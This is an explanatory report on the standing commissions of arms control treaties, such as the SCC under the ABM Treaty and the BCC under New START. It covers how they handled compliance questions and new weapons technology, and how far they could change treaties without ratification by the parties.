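# Standing Consultative Bodies for Updating Arms Agreements to New Technology

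## What a standing treaty body is and why arms agreements have one

A standing treaty body is a committee that the parties to a treaty set up to look after it for as long as it is in force. In arms control, where states agree to limit or ban weapons, such a committee settles doubts about what the treaty requires, works out procedures that the negotiators left open, and considers what to do when the weapons change. Most of the bodies in this report are commissions of government delegates, but one is a board of scientists.

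The first of the commissions dates from the Cold War. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had many nuclear missiles that could reach the other's territory, and in November 1969 they opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to limit them. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) traces the idea of a permanent body to the first session of those talks, where delegates expected problems to come up under any agreement and wanted a regular place to deal with them. In May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, and that December they set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to serve both agreements.

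### Limiting weapons by describing them

A treaty can only limit weapons that its text describes, and engineers keep developing new ones after it is signed. Negotiators have tried several ways of writing descriptions that will still apply as weapons change.

The 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, defines an ABM system in Article II by its function, which is to counter long-range ballistic missiles or their elements in flight. The article then describes such a system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which were the parts of a missile defence in 1972. A laser that could one day do the interceptor's job would seem to fit the functional definition, even though lasers are not among the listed parts. The negotiators foresaw this possibility and agreed that the parties would discuss limits on any system that worked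 on "other physical principles".

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) relies more on measurement. It banned ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The text names the types that existed in 1987, such as the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, and gives a rule for any missile not listed. A ballistic missile's range is the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it. A cruise missile's range is the distance it can fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. The ban therefore covered missiles that nobody had yet designed, but not missiles of the same range launched from ships or aircraft. Parties can also dispute a particular missile's range, as they did in the treaty's last years over a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729.

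New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026, names existing types of missile, launcher and bomber and allows each side to modernise and replace them. Under the *New START Treaty*, a new model within a category that the treaty already limits is a "new type", which its owner must show to the other side at an exhibition so that inspectors can confirm its technical characteristics. A strategic weapon that fits no existing category is a "new kind". If a party believes a new kind is emerging, it may raise the question in the treaty's commission, but the article sets out no further steps.

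### Checking what the other side does

A state complies with a treaty when its conduct matches its obligations. No court or outside inspectorate judged compliance with the US-Soviet agreements. Each government monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means. The ABM Treaty protected this monitoring by barring each side from interfering with the other's sensors or deliberately hiding things from them.

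A satellite photograph of a large radar under construction does not establish what the radar is for, and the ABM Treaty set different rules for different purposes. A radar built for missile defence counted against the limits. A new radar for early warning of attack was lawful only if it stood on the edge of the country and faced outward. A government that saw something suspicious could accuse the other in public, quietly gather evidence, or raise a compliance question, which is a formal request for an explanation. The treaty's standing commission let it raise that question in private.

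Treaty parties could exchange messages through ordinary embassies, but a standing body adds people who know the treaty's issues and a duty to meet. The INF Treaty, for example, required the parties to meet in the Special Verification Commission (SVC) if either asked, to resolve questions of compliance and to agree on measures to improve the treaty.

### Five responses to a change in technology

When a weapon no longer fits its description in a treaty, the parties can do nothing, interpret the existing text, make a technical change, amend the treaty, or withdraw. The parties to the ABM Treaty did all five in thirty years.

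The treaty required a joint review every five years. The SCC held the first in the autumn of 1977, and the two sides concluded that the treaty had worked well and needed no amendment at that time. A scheduled review makes it harder for governments to leave a treaty as it is without considering whether it should change.

Interpretation settles what a treaty's text means without changing it. When the parties write down a shared reading of a term, or a rule for applying it, the result is an agreed statement. The ABM Treaty came with several. Article V banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time, and an agreed statement made clear that the ban also covered a single interceptor carrying several independently guided warheads. Commissions can also produce such readings later. In December 1991 the delegations to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), the body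 of the START I treaty, signed the State Department's *Joint Statement on Designations for Parking Sites* (1991), which clarified a reference to the parking sites of missile-carrying trains. Most of this work is similarly technical. One government can also reinterpret a treaty alone, but its reading does not bind the other side.

Parties can make technical changes to a protocol, an annex or a procedure more simply than they can amend a treaty. The ABM Treaty required each side to destroy any systems above the limits "under agreed procedures" and left the SCC to agree on those procedures. According to the CIA report, the commission finished them in June 1974, at its third session, and the two governments signed them in Moscow on 3 July. Later treaties gave their commissions a general power to make technical changes. The New START parties, for example, could use their commission to change the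 treaty's Protocol, a long attachment of definitions and procedures, as long as the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations".

Amendment changes the obligations themselves. That same day in Moscow, the governments signed a second kind of document, a protocol that cut the number of areas each side could defend against missiles from two to one. Because it changed what each country could deploy, it needed ratification under the terms printed with the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972). When a state ratifies an agreement, it confirms through its own constitutional procedures that it will be bound by what its representatives signed. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. This can go fairly quickly. The ABM Treaty took a little over four months from signature to entry into force. START I took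 more than three years, largely because the Soviet Union broke up in between and had to be replaced by four successor states, by the count of NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

NTI's *ABM Treaty*, an overview of the treaty's history, reports that the Clinton administration proposed amendments in January 2000 that would have permitted a missile-defence site in Alaska. Russia preferred to keep the treaty as it was. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended six months later. The withdrawal clause required the departing country to state the "extraordinary events" that had put its supreme interests at risk, but it did not require the other side's consent.

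The SCC had a smaller role in more drastic responses. Its delegates could conduct a review, record a shared interpretation, and write procedures. They could consider proposals for amendment but could not bring one into force, and they had no say over withdrawal. The boundary between interpretation and amendment is awkward because a new interpretation of an existing word, like a new article, can change what a country may build.

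### A general ban combined with a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, reduces the problem by splitting the description in two. Its ban covers any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Under this rule, called the general-purpose criterion, chlorine is lawful when used to treat drinking water but is a chemical weapon when loaded into an artillery shell.

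Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, accompany the ban and determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The nerve agent sarin is on Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, while chlorine is on none of the schedules. Using a newly invented nerve agent as a weapon is already illegal, but the schedules do not require states to declare it or inspectors to check for it routinely until the member states add it.

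That is a better position than the missile treaties were in, but the criterion depends on intent, which inspectors cannot test for by taking samples. It also seems hard to apply to a treaty that allows a limited number of weapons, because a limit needs a more precise definition of the weapon than a ban does. New START let each side deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, so both sides had to agree on what counted as a deployed missile or bomber.

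### Commissions and advisory boards

The members of a commission speak for governments. On the SCC, each side had a commissioner and a deputy with their own staff, and the American delegation worked from instructions that the president had approved. The Soviet counterpart of the first US commissioner, S. N. Graybeal, was a brigadier general. A commission's agreement is an agreement between the governments, so it can do nothing if one of them refuses. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, the SCC also could not impose sanctions on a violator. Such commissions can produce commitments, some of them very narrow. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012), for example, settled how much flight-test data the United States and Russia would each hand over under New START for each missile launch they reported on.

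A scientific board has a different job. The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), follows the science relevant to the treaty and reports on it to the OPCW's head, the Director-General. Every five years it also writes a larger report for the conference at which member states review the treaty. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page describes a group of 25 independent experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Director-General appoints them for their expertise, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Past subjects include the convergence of chemistry and biology and new approaches to verification, and temporary working groups take on specific questions.

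The Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) can therefore give states unwelcome advice, but it cannot change the schedules. The commissions, by contrast, could adopt decisions, but their technical experts attended as members of national delegations under rules such as the State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*.

| Body | Treaty | Treaty in force | Members | Main task | Still in force in October 2026? |
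|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), set up 1972 | ABM Treaty; also served other SALT-era agreements | 1972–2002 (ABM Treaty) | Delegates of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia and other successor states | Compliance questions, dismantling procedures, treaty reviews | No; the United States withdrew |
| Special Verification Commission (SVC) | INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Delegates of the United States and the Soviet Union, later its successor states | Compliance questions, measures to improve the treaty | No; the United States withdrew |
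| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) | START I | 1994–2009 | Delegates of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Compliance questions, additional measures, new kinds of strategic arms | No; it expired |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) | New START | 2011–2026 | Delegates of the United States and Russia | Implementation, changes to the Protocol, new kinds of strategic arms | No; it expired |
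| Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) | CWC | Since 1997 | 25 independent experts | Advice to the Director-General on science and technology | Yes |

Four of the five treaties are no longer in force, but that alone doesn't show that their commissions failed. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date and ended because one party withdrew. The two START treaties reached the end of their terms. START I allowed any number of five-year extensions if the parties agreed. New START allowed only one, which the two governments used in February 2021 (NTI, *New START Treaty*). When the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, no binding limits replaced it (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Its commission had no power to extend it again, which would have required an amendment or a new treaty.

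## Mandate and procedure: how a question is raised and answered

The SCC was the oldest of the four commissions, and the later ones kept much of its design. In Article XIII of the ABM Treaty the two governments agreed to use it to:

- (a) consider questions about compliance, and about related situations that might be ambiguous;
- (b) give each other, voluntarily, the information that either thought necessary for confidence in compliance;
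- (c) consider cases of unintended interference with national technical means;
- (d) consider changes in the strategic situation that bore on the treaty (*future technology*);
- (e) agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling missile defences;
- (f) consider proposals for making the treaty more viable, including amendments (*future technology*);
- (g) consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

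A new weapon could come before the SCC under task (d), as a change in the strategic situation, under (f), as a reason to amend the treaty, or perhaps under (g). Under all three, the delegates were only to "consider" the matter, so the governments gave the SCC little authority over new technology beyond discussing it. The only task that called for agreement was (e), which dealt with dismantling equipment.

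The two governments made limited use of that permission. According to *SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool*, a mid-1980s article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, neither had yet chosen to use the commission to negotiate or amend an arms agreement. It had mostly dealt with implementation and compliance. Sidney Graybeal, who led the US side until 1976, and Robert Buchheim, who took over in 1977, described that work in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, a hearing held in secret in September 1979 and published that November.

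The Senate was then considering SALT II, a treaty on offensive weapons that never entered into force. It would have given the SCC the task of agreeing on criteria for deciding which future aircraft counted as heavy bombers. Graybeal said that American officials were finding this difficult among themselves and had not yet tried to negotiate it with the Soviets. He also wanted negotiators to resolve problems in the treaty itself rather than "solve" them by referring them to the SCC. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow for aircraft that do not exist yet.

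### The memorandum and the nine regulations

The memorandum of 21 December 1972 that created the SCC has six short articles. It required the commissioners to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and let either of them call an extra session after reasonable notice. It also made the commission responsible for a third agreement, a 1971 accord on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

The regulations on procedure came later. A working group drawn from the SALT delegations finished drafting them on 29 May 1973, according to the CIA, and the commissioners signed them the next day at their first official meeting. The nine regulations, numbered in parentheses here, fit on a page. The commission had an American and a Soviet component (1), whose commissioners took turns presiding (2). Each commissioner was to tell the other in advance what he meant to raise, "when possible", but could bring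 up any matter within the commission's competence at a meeting (3). The two could also write or speak to each other between sessions (4). Either component could invite advisers and experts (5), and the commission could set up working groups (6). If necessary, the delegates could record the results of a discussion in English and Russian (7). The proceedings were private (8), and each side paid its own expenses (9).

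### From an intelligence finding to an answer

The United States did much of its work on a compliance question in Washington before raising it with the Soviet commissioner. In 1973, for example, it learned that the Soviets were building silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile sites. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the freeze on new launchers that the two countries had accepted the year before.

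By 1979 a finding like this went first to an intelligence steering group on monitoring, and then to a working group on SCC business in the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and defence policy. The working group reviewed the evidence and recommended whether to raise the matter. If necessary, the heads of the departments and agencies looked at it too. Graybeal was careful to separate the work of intelligence analysts, who reported what the Soviets were doing, from that of policy officials, who decided whether it amounted to a violation. The president, not the commissioner, then decided whether to raise the matter.

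Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether officials had any guidelines for choosing among questions. Buchheim offered only common-sense ones. The United States should not raise something trivial, expose an intelligence source, or spend more on collecting evidence than the subject was worth. A question also had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement, because simply asking the Soviets what they were up to somewhere "would lead to madness". Beyond that, he said, the choice was ad hoc and probably ought to be.

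Raising a question could be slow. The Soviets first tested the SS-19 missile in April 1973, but the United States did not raise its size in the SCC until early 1975. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that analysts had needed time to measure the missile's volume, and Graybeal added that officials had argued over how to approach the problem. Graybeal defended waiting in general until the facts were clear, because a government that accused too hastily might hurt itself.

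Once the president had approved a question, the American commissioner could notify his counterpart and put it on the agenda of the next session, or ask for a special session. The United States asked for a special session in early 1975, and the Soviets agreed without serious difficulty. The meetings in Geneva generally alternated between the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one. The two sides met in plenary sessions, in working groups for drafting, and in smaller meetings of the commissioners, their deputies and their executive secretaries. The Soviet commissioner preferred to discuss the more sensitive questions in the smaller meetings, although the two sides still read formal statements to each other there. A senior intelligence officer on the American delegation advised on what it could say without revealing how the United States knew it.

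The delegation that received a question then referred it to its own government. When the Soviets raised a question, the American delegation reported it to Washington by priority cable the same day, and Graybeal inferred from the replies he received that his own questions reached the Soviet leadership. The Soviets said the unfamiliar silos housed launch-control equipment. The delegations discussed this explanation during 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence continued to monitor the silos. In early 1977 the United States concluded that the explanation was true and decided to close the matter.

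No one ruled on the question; the government that had asked it became satisfied with the answer and stopped asking. Other questions ended in a written understanding or moved to another forum. The SS-19 dispute, for instance, went to the SALT II negotiators because Graybeal thought that bargaining over one issue in two places could easily lead a government to "buy the same horse twice".

According to Buchheim, the commission spent only a small fraction of its time on compliance questions and most of it on implementation, such as procedures for dismantling launchers. The two sides shared the compliance time about equally, which he did not think was a coincidence. When Soviet conduct began to dominate the agenda, the Soviets made sure to raise questions about American conduct too.

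### No vote, judge, secretariat or deadline

Each side had one commissioner, so a vote could only have confirmed an agreement or recorded a deadlock, and the rules offered no way to break a deadlock. There was no judge, so each government had to decide for itself whether to accept the other's explanations. Each component had its own executive secretary, but the commission had no neutral secretariat to keep a common file, gather evidence or remind the parties that a question was still open.

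The lack of a deadline was probably the easiest of these gaps to exploit. Either commissioner could obtain a session, but neither the memorandum nor the regulations set a date for an answer, and under Article XIII the parties supplied information voluntarily. A government willing to accept the resulting suspicion could leave a question unanswered for years.

*The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, took this criticism further. It rejected the assumption that a government could bring a complaint to the SCC, expect a satisfactory response, and thereby promote compliance. The paper argued that Soviet conduct, above all a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, had "proved false" this assumption and several others. The *Bulletin* article was friendlier to the commission but also conceded that it could succeed only when the leaders in both capitals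 wanted a solution they could share. The two accounts seem to differ mainly over how much anyone should have expected of the SCC, and less over what it could do.

### What the later commissions changed

The INF Treaty created the SVC but did not set out its procedures in detail, so the delegates had to negotiate a separate memorandum, which they signed on 20 December 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors were carrying out more than 200 inspections under the treaty during those talks.

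The negotiators of START I wrote the JCIC's rules into a protocol and tried to fix problems they had met in the SVC. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* reports that the Soviets had resisted holding an SVC session on a single issue, the cost of carrying out the treaty. The new protocol therefore required a session no matter how few questions were on the agenda. It also gave a party 14 days to reply to a request for a session.

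The protocol added a special session for urgent compliance concerns, a procedure the analysis describes as having no precedent in recent agreements. After one party requested a session, the other had seven days to respond and could propose a different date, up to ten days after the one first proposed. The session could last no more than 30 days, so a party could not prolong the talks much beyond 40 days from the first proposed date. The requesting party could also propose a visit to the site in question, but the other party could refuse.

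These deadlines applied to the meetings, but neither side had to accept the other's explanation by the end of one. According to the analysis, regular sessions had no time limit.

| Commission | Who could call a session | How often it met | What it could agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCC | Either commissioner | At least twice a year | Dismantling procedures, clarifications, its own regulations |
| SVC | Either party | On request | Answers to compliance questions, measures to improve the treaty |
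| JCIC | Either side | On request, with special sessions for urgent concerns | Answers to compliance questions, additional measures, changes to its protocol that left substantive rights and obligations alone |
| BCC | Either party | At least twice a year, unless the parties agreed otherwise | Exchanges of flight-test data, release of treaty information, changes to the Protocol that left substantive rights and obligations alone |

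The wording in the last column is broad, and the SVC used its entry for practical work. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Implementation Agreements* (1998) reports that five states signed seven agreements in Geneva in November 1998, all drawn up in the commission.

START I also left the JCIC a specific question about future missiles. The treaty set a minimum number of warheads for certain new types, calculated by dividing 40 percent of the weight the missile could throw by the weight of the lightest warhead-carrying vehicle tested on it and rounding down. If the missile's front section, the part that carries the warheads, had a fundamentally new design, the parties had to agree in the JCIC on whether the 40 percent rule applied, according to the treaty text published by the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor. This instruction was more precise than "consider changes in the strategic situation" because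 it specified both the design change that would make the old formula doubtful and the forum for settling the matter.

The Soviet Union's collapse then turned a two-party commission into one with five members. Under the State Department's text of the protocol, as few as two parties could meet and sign an agreement, as long as one was the United States. Absent parties then had 30 days to accept or object. Silence normally counted as consent, but any signatory could exclude an agreement from that rule. The rule dealt with absence and delay, but an objection still blocked the agreement, so a majority could not impose it on a party that objected.

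New START went back to regular meetings at least twice a year, but a timetable works only if both governments attend. In a February 2023 statement, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), NATO's governing council complained that Russia had refused to convene a session within the time the treaty allowed. The parties also had to agree in the BCC each year on how many missile launches to share data about, which they could not do without a meeting.

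### The argument over secrecy

Regulation 8 of the SCC kept the commission's proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim credited this rule with much of the commission's success. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet delegates would tolerate almost any language in a confidential meeting, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same accusation in public. Graybeal said that privacy also let the two sides clear up ambiguities before outsiders decided that they were violations and that the agreements were collapsing.

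Critics suspected that the privacy was protecting violations. Melvin Laird, a former US defence secretary, had charged in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets were flagrantly breaking their agreements, and the columnist Jack Anderson had just accused the administration of presenting Soviet cheating as a success. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts. Muskie worried that the public, hearing a specific charge and a general assurance, was more likely to believe the charge.

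Senator John Glenn was more concerned about what happened in Washington. Six congressional committees received a record of any understanding reached in the SCC, but not the minutes of the interagency group that recommended which questions to raise. An administration anxious to protect its treaty might therefore quietly drop an awkward question. Graybeal replied that an administration which believed in arms control would want to raise doubts early, before they got worse. Regulation 8 had little to do with Glenn's complaint, because it covered discussions with the Soviets. The United States could have told Congress more about its own deliberations without asking Moscow.

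The rule was also less strict than it appeared. Graybeal explained that the Americans had made clear while negotiating it that the US government could publish results, or even proceedings, without either commissioner's consent if it judged this to be in the national interest. When the administration released a paper on Soviet compliance in February 1978, the Soviets objected the next month. The Americans explained why they needed to inform the public, and as of mid-1979 the Soviets had not formally raised the matter again.

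The case for privacy rests largely on the testimony of the men who ran the commission, but one episode gives it some support. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they were behind schedule in dismantling old missile launchers before the United States had raised the subject. Howard Stoertz, a US intelligence officer, judged that the admission must have been difficult and would have needed approval at the highest level. Such an admission is easier to imagine in private, though this does not prove that privacy led to it. The episode also supports the critics, because readers of Anderson's column about it could not check whether he had described the breach correctly. The detailed dismantling procedures were still secret at Soviet request.

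Graybeal suggested keeping discussions private while they were under way and reconsidering whether to publish the results. Similarly, under START I, the JCIC's work was confidential, but documents recording its agreements were public unless the commission decided otherwise. Under New START, each government could publish data about its own forces and the overall totals for both countries, but it needed agreement in the BCC to release the other information it obtained through the treaty.

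## What a body may change without a new ratification

When two delegations reach an agreement in a commission, they may be clarifying what the treaty already means, adjusting a procedure, or changing what each country owes the other. The document they sign can look much the same in all three cases, but whether they can conclude the agreement themselves or must send it home for ratification depends on which kind of agreement it is.

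### Agreeing on what the words mean

The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement about how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply the treaty, and any later practice that establishes their agreement on its meaning.

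The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, as the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Senate, notes. This makes little difference here because Article 31 also reflects customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explains its view of how these provisions work in *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), which contains 13 conclusions with long commentaries. The text of the conclusions is also in the UN General Assembly resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), which brought them to the attention of governments.

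A later agreement between the parties can narrow or widen the range of possible readings of a treaty. The agreement need not itself be legally binding, but the parties must share an understanding of what the treaty means and know that they share it. A purely practical arrangement doesn't qualify. For example, two governments could agree to skip inspections during an epidemic without taking any position on what the inspection articles mean.

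A state may also accept another's practice by staying silent when the circumstances call for a reaction. A delegate who hears the other side explain, session after session, why a new missile falls outside the treaty therefore has a legal as well as a political reason to object. The International Law Commission was more cautious about independent experts, concluding that nobody should presume governments accept a treaty expert body's published interpretation because they stay silent. That conclusion does not cover organs of international organisations, so it may not apply directly to the OPCW's scientists.

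### Where interpretation ends

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. The amendment need not take the same form as the original. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice considered an understanding that Argentina and Uruguay had supposedly reached in their joint river commission. The court held that such an understanding would bind the two countries as far as they had consented to it, even if it appeared only in the commission's minutes. The court also held that they could agree to depart from their treaty's procedures for a particular project, but found that they had not met the conditions for doing so.

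A document's title is a poor guide to its legal effect if minutes can sometimes serve as a treaty. The International Law Commission conceded that the line between interpretation and amendment is sometimes "difficult, if not impossible, to fix". It therefore presumed that parties who agree on something while applying a treaty mean to interpret it rather than amend it. Courts and governments usually give the parties wide latitude to interpret a treaty, which can extend beyond the ordinary meaning of its words.

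The World Trade Organization's appeals body held that an agreement on how to "apply" a treaty cannot create new obligations or prolong ones that were due to expire. Practice without an explicit agreement is an even weaker basis for changing a treaty. The diplomats who negotiated the Vienna Convention voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article that would have let parties modify a treaty through practice alone. Many scholars think such modification is possible anyway, but international courts have mostly avoided endorsing it.

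International law therefore places fairly few limits on treaty changes that two governments agree on. The treaty's own amendment clause and national constitutions set stricter limits.

### New START's shortcut

New START had sixteen articles and a much longer Protocol, with ten parts and three annexes. The U.S. Department of State's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* has about 22 pages on the main treaty and about 170 on the Protocol and annexes. Both countries ratified the treaty, Protocol and annexes together, because Article XIV made the Protocol an integral part of the treaty. Without a simpler process, changing even a minor inspection procedure would have meant ratifying an amendment.

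Under the first paragraph of Article XV, an amendment entered into force in the same way as the treaty itself, which meant ratification by both countries. The second paragraph covered changes to the Protocol "that do not affect substantive rights or obligations under this Treaty". The parties were to agree on these in the BCC "without resorting to the procedure for making amendments".

The BCC could not use this power to change the sixteen articles, even slightly. The condition about substance is harder to apply, because Article XV did not define "substantive" or name anyone to settle disagreements about it. A sensible test is whether the change would give one country a significant new claim on the other or take away an existing one.

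If the two delegations wanted to replace a paper inspection form with an electronic one that asked the same questions and added a box for the radiation detector's serial number, the BCC could adopt it. Inspectors already had the right to use these detectors to confirm that certain objects on a missile were not nuclear. The new form would not let them see anything more, and neither country would have to give up a weapon. The BCC's actual work included a similar agreement on tamper-detection equipment in September 2012, according to a list kept by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. But if the new form also required the host country to report where its missile submarines would patrol, it would create a substantive obligation.

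Suppose one country builds 20 nuclear-armed intercontinental drones, and the parties want to count them. If the country already had 690 deployed missiles and bombers, ten short of the limit in Article II, adding a category for drones would bring its total to 710, and it would have to retire ten weapons. The new category would therefore change the country's obligations and require new wording in Article II, which the BCC had no power to write.

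The delegates might try to avoid this by editing a definition instead. New START's definitions were in Part One of the Protocol, and the U.S. Department of State explained that the drafters wrote them to cover modernised replacements for existing weapons. Widening the definition of a heavy bomber to include the drones would leave Article II unchanged, but the country would still have to retire ten weapons. So the change would need ratification even though the edit was confined to the Protocol.

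If the existing definition could reasonably cover the drones, the two governments could agree in the BCC that it did. That would be an interpretation, which would not need ratification, and the country would again lose ten weapons. Two changes with the same military effect can therefore require quite different approval, depending on how broadly the existing definition can be read, so governments have an incentive to stretch it.

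The length of an edit also doesn't indicate whether it needs ratification. Article III counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, no matter how many it could carry. Changing "one" to "ten" would add 540 warheads to the official total of a country with 60 deployed bombers, when the limit was 1,550.

A treaty can authorise an important decision in advance, as New START did for its own five-year extension. According to the Russian foreign ministry's statement in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, the key step was a phone call between Presidents Putin and Biden on 26 January 2021. The extension took effect eight days later. It prolonged every limit in the treaty, but the US Senate did not have to vote again because it had approved the extension clause in 2010.

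The CWC has its own simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, which has to work for a much larger group of states.

### Why the Senate attached conditions

American presidents can make many international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service calls these executive agreements, and one of its categories is agreements made under an existing treaty. An agreement in the BCC seems to fit that category, because the president's officials negotiate the details under a treaty the Senate has approved.

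Senators have worried that a president who lacked the votes for an amendment could make the same change and call it something else. In the 1980s they fought the Reagan administration's claim that it could interpret the ABM Treaty differently from how earlier officials had explained it to the Senate. Opponents called this theory the Sofaer Doctrine, after the State Department's legal adviser. The Senate rejected it in a condition attached to the INF Treaty in 1988. Biden, a Democratic senator, and Ritch, a senior aide on the Foreign Relations Committee, later defended the condition as necessary.

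In *When Is an Amendment Not an Amendment*, David Koplow (1992) of Georgetown University warned that the president and Congress were heading for another constitutional conflict, this one over modifying arms control agreements without the Senate. He thought it could become "bitter, protracted, and ultimately destructive" for national security policy, and he hoped they would find a solution both could accept before then.

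Koplow's problem, in which two governments modify a treaty together, is in one way harder for the Senate than the earlier problem of a president reinterpreting a treaty alone. The other country can object to a president's reinterpretation, and usually has good reason to. But it has already agreed to a joint modification, and under international law the two governments are presumed to be only interpreting the treaty. Senators may therefore be the only people left with both a reason and the standing to object.

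Part of his prediction came true within a few years, when the Senate fought the Clinton administration over its 1997 missile-defence agreements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) had already suggested another way around the two-thirds rule. It advised the White House that Congress could, by a majority in each house, authorise the president to make substantial changes to an arms control treaty by executive agreement. Because this was the executive branch's own opinion, the Senate had no obligation to share it.

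The Senate's main protection is its power to attach conditions when it approves a treaty. If it changes the treaty's text, the president has to take the new wording back to the other country, which can refuse it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS* quotes a 2015 finding by congressional researchers that the Senate had never made its consent to an arms control treaty depend on changing the terms. Most of its conditions applied only to American activities and policies, so they bound the president without reopening the negotiations.

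The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, subject to conditions printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Condition 8 applied when the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) was going to consider additional measures to make the treaty work better, or to consider whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon. At least 15 days before the meeting, the president had to consult the chairman and the senior minority member of the Foreign Relations Committee on whether the proposal would amount to an amendment that needed the Senate's consent.

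| Type of change under New START | What the two governments had to do | What the US Senate had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interpretation | Agree on what the existing text meant | No vote; two senators consulted if the BCC was considering a new kind of weapon |
| Technical change to the Protocol | Agree on new wording in the BCC | No vote; the Senate had approved this procedure in 2010 |
| Amendment | Agree on the amendment, then ratify it | Consent by a two-thirds vote |

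Condition 8 gave senators advance notice but no power to block a change. It also did not mention the technical changes to the Protocol, so a president who classified a proposal as purely technical could argue that no consultation was needed.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, nevertheless called the Senate's conditions and related provisions "extraordinary, and in some respects unprecedented" in Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*, written after the committee vote. He was surprised that the White House had accepted them. The committee's text also included an understanding that any new limit on missile defences, even one agreed in the BCC, would need the Senate's consent. The consultation requirement did have a milder precedent. In a resolution on the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which the Arms Control Association reproduces, the Senate said it expected consultations before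 meetings of that treaty's commission.

In a text published by Arms Control Wonk as *Russian New START Resolution*, Russian legislators went further than the treaty, saying that the BCC should settle whether New START applied to a new kind of weapon before either country deployed it.

### Speed, expertise and consent

There is a strong practical case for letting a commission make small changes. Ratification takes up the time of busy people. The Congressional Research Service found that the Senate generally considered a treaty within a year, but that some treaties languished because nobody with enough time took an interest in them. In an extreme case, the Genocide Convention waited from 1949 to 1986. Delegates to a commission, meanwhile, can bring in the people who carry out inspections. A two-thirds Senate vote on a new type of seal for a missile canister would add very little to the quality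 of the decision.

In *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*, Kartchner and Pitman (2002) described a broader loss of confidence in formal treaties. They cited the long delays over START II, a 1993 agreement that never entered into force, as one reason for growing interest in less formal arrangements.

But ratification is often slow because of political disagreement, which a faster procedure does not resolve. When there was enough support, New START went from signature to entry into force in just under ten months. A commission can take longer than that if one government refuses to meet. The argument from expertise also has a limit. An engineer can explain what a radiation detector will pick up, but this doesn't qualify her to decide how many missiles her country should give up in exchange for using it.

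Supporters of legislative consent focus on that last kind of decision. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Right to Approve ABM Treaty Changes Must Be Upheld* argued that admitting new parties to the ABM Treaty would essentially create a new treaty. It warned that the Senate "risks becoming simply a rubber stamp" if it lets this happen without a vote. The think tank was campaigning on a particular dispute, but the principle is reasonable, because senators who accept a limit of 700 missiles and bombers have not agreed to whatever limit a later president might negotiate in Geneva.

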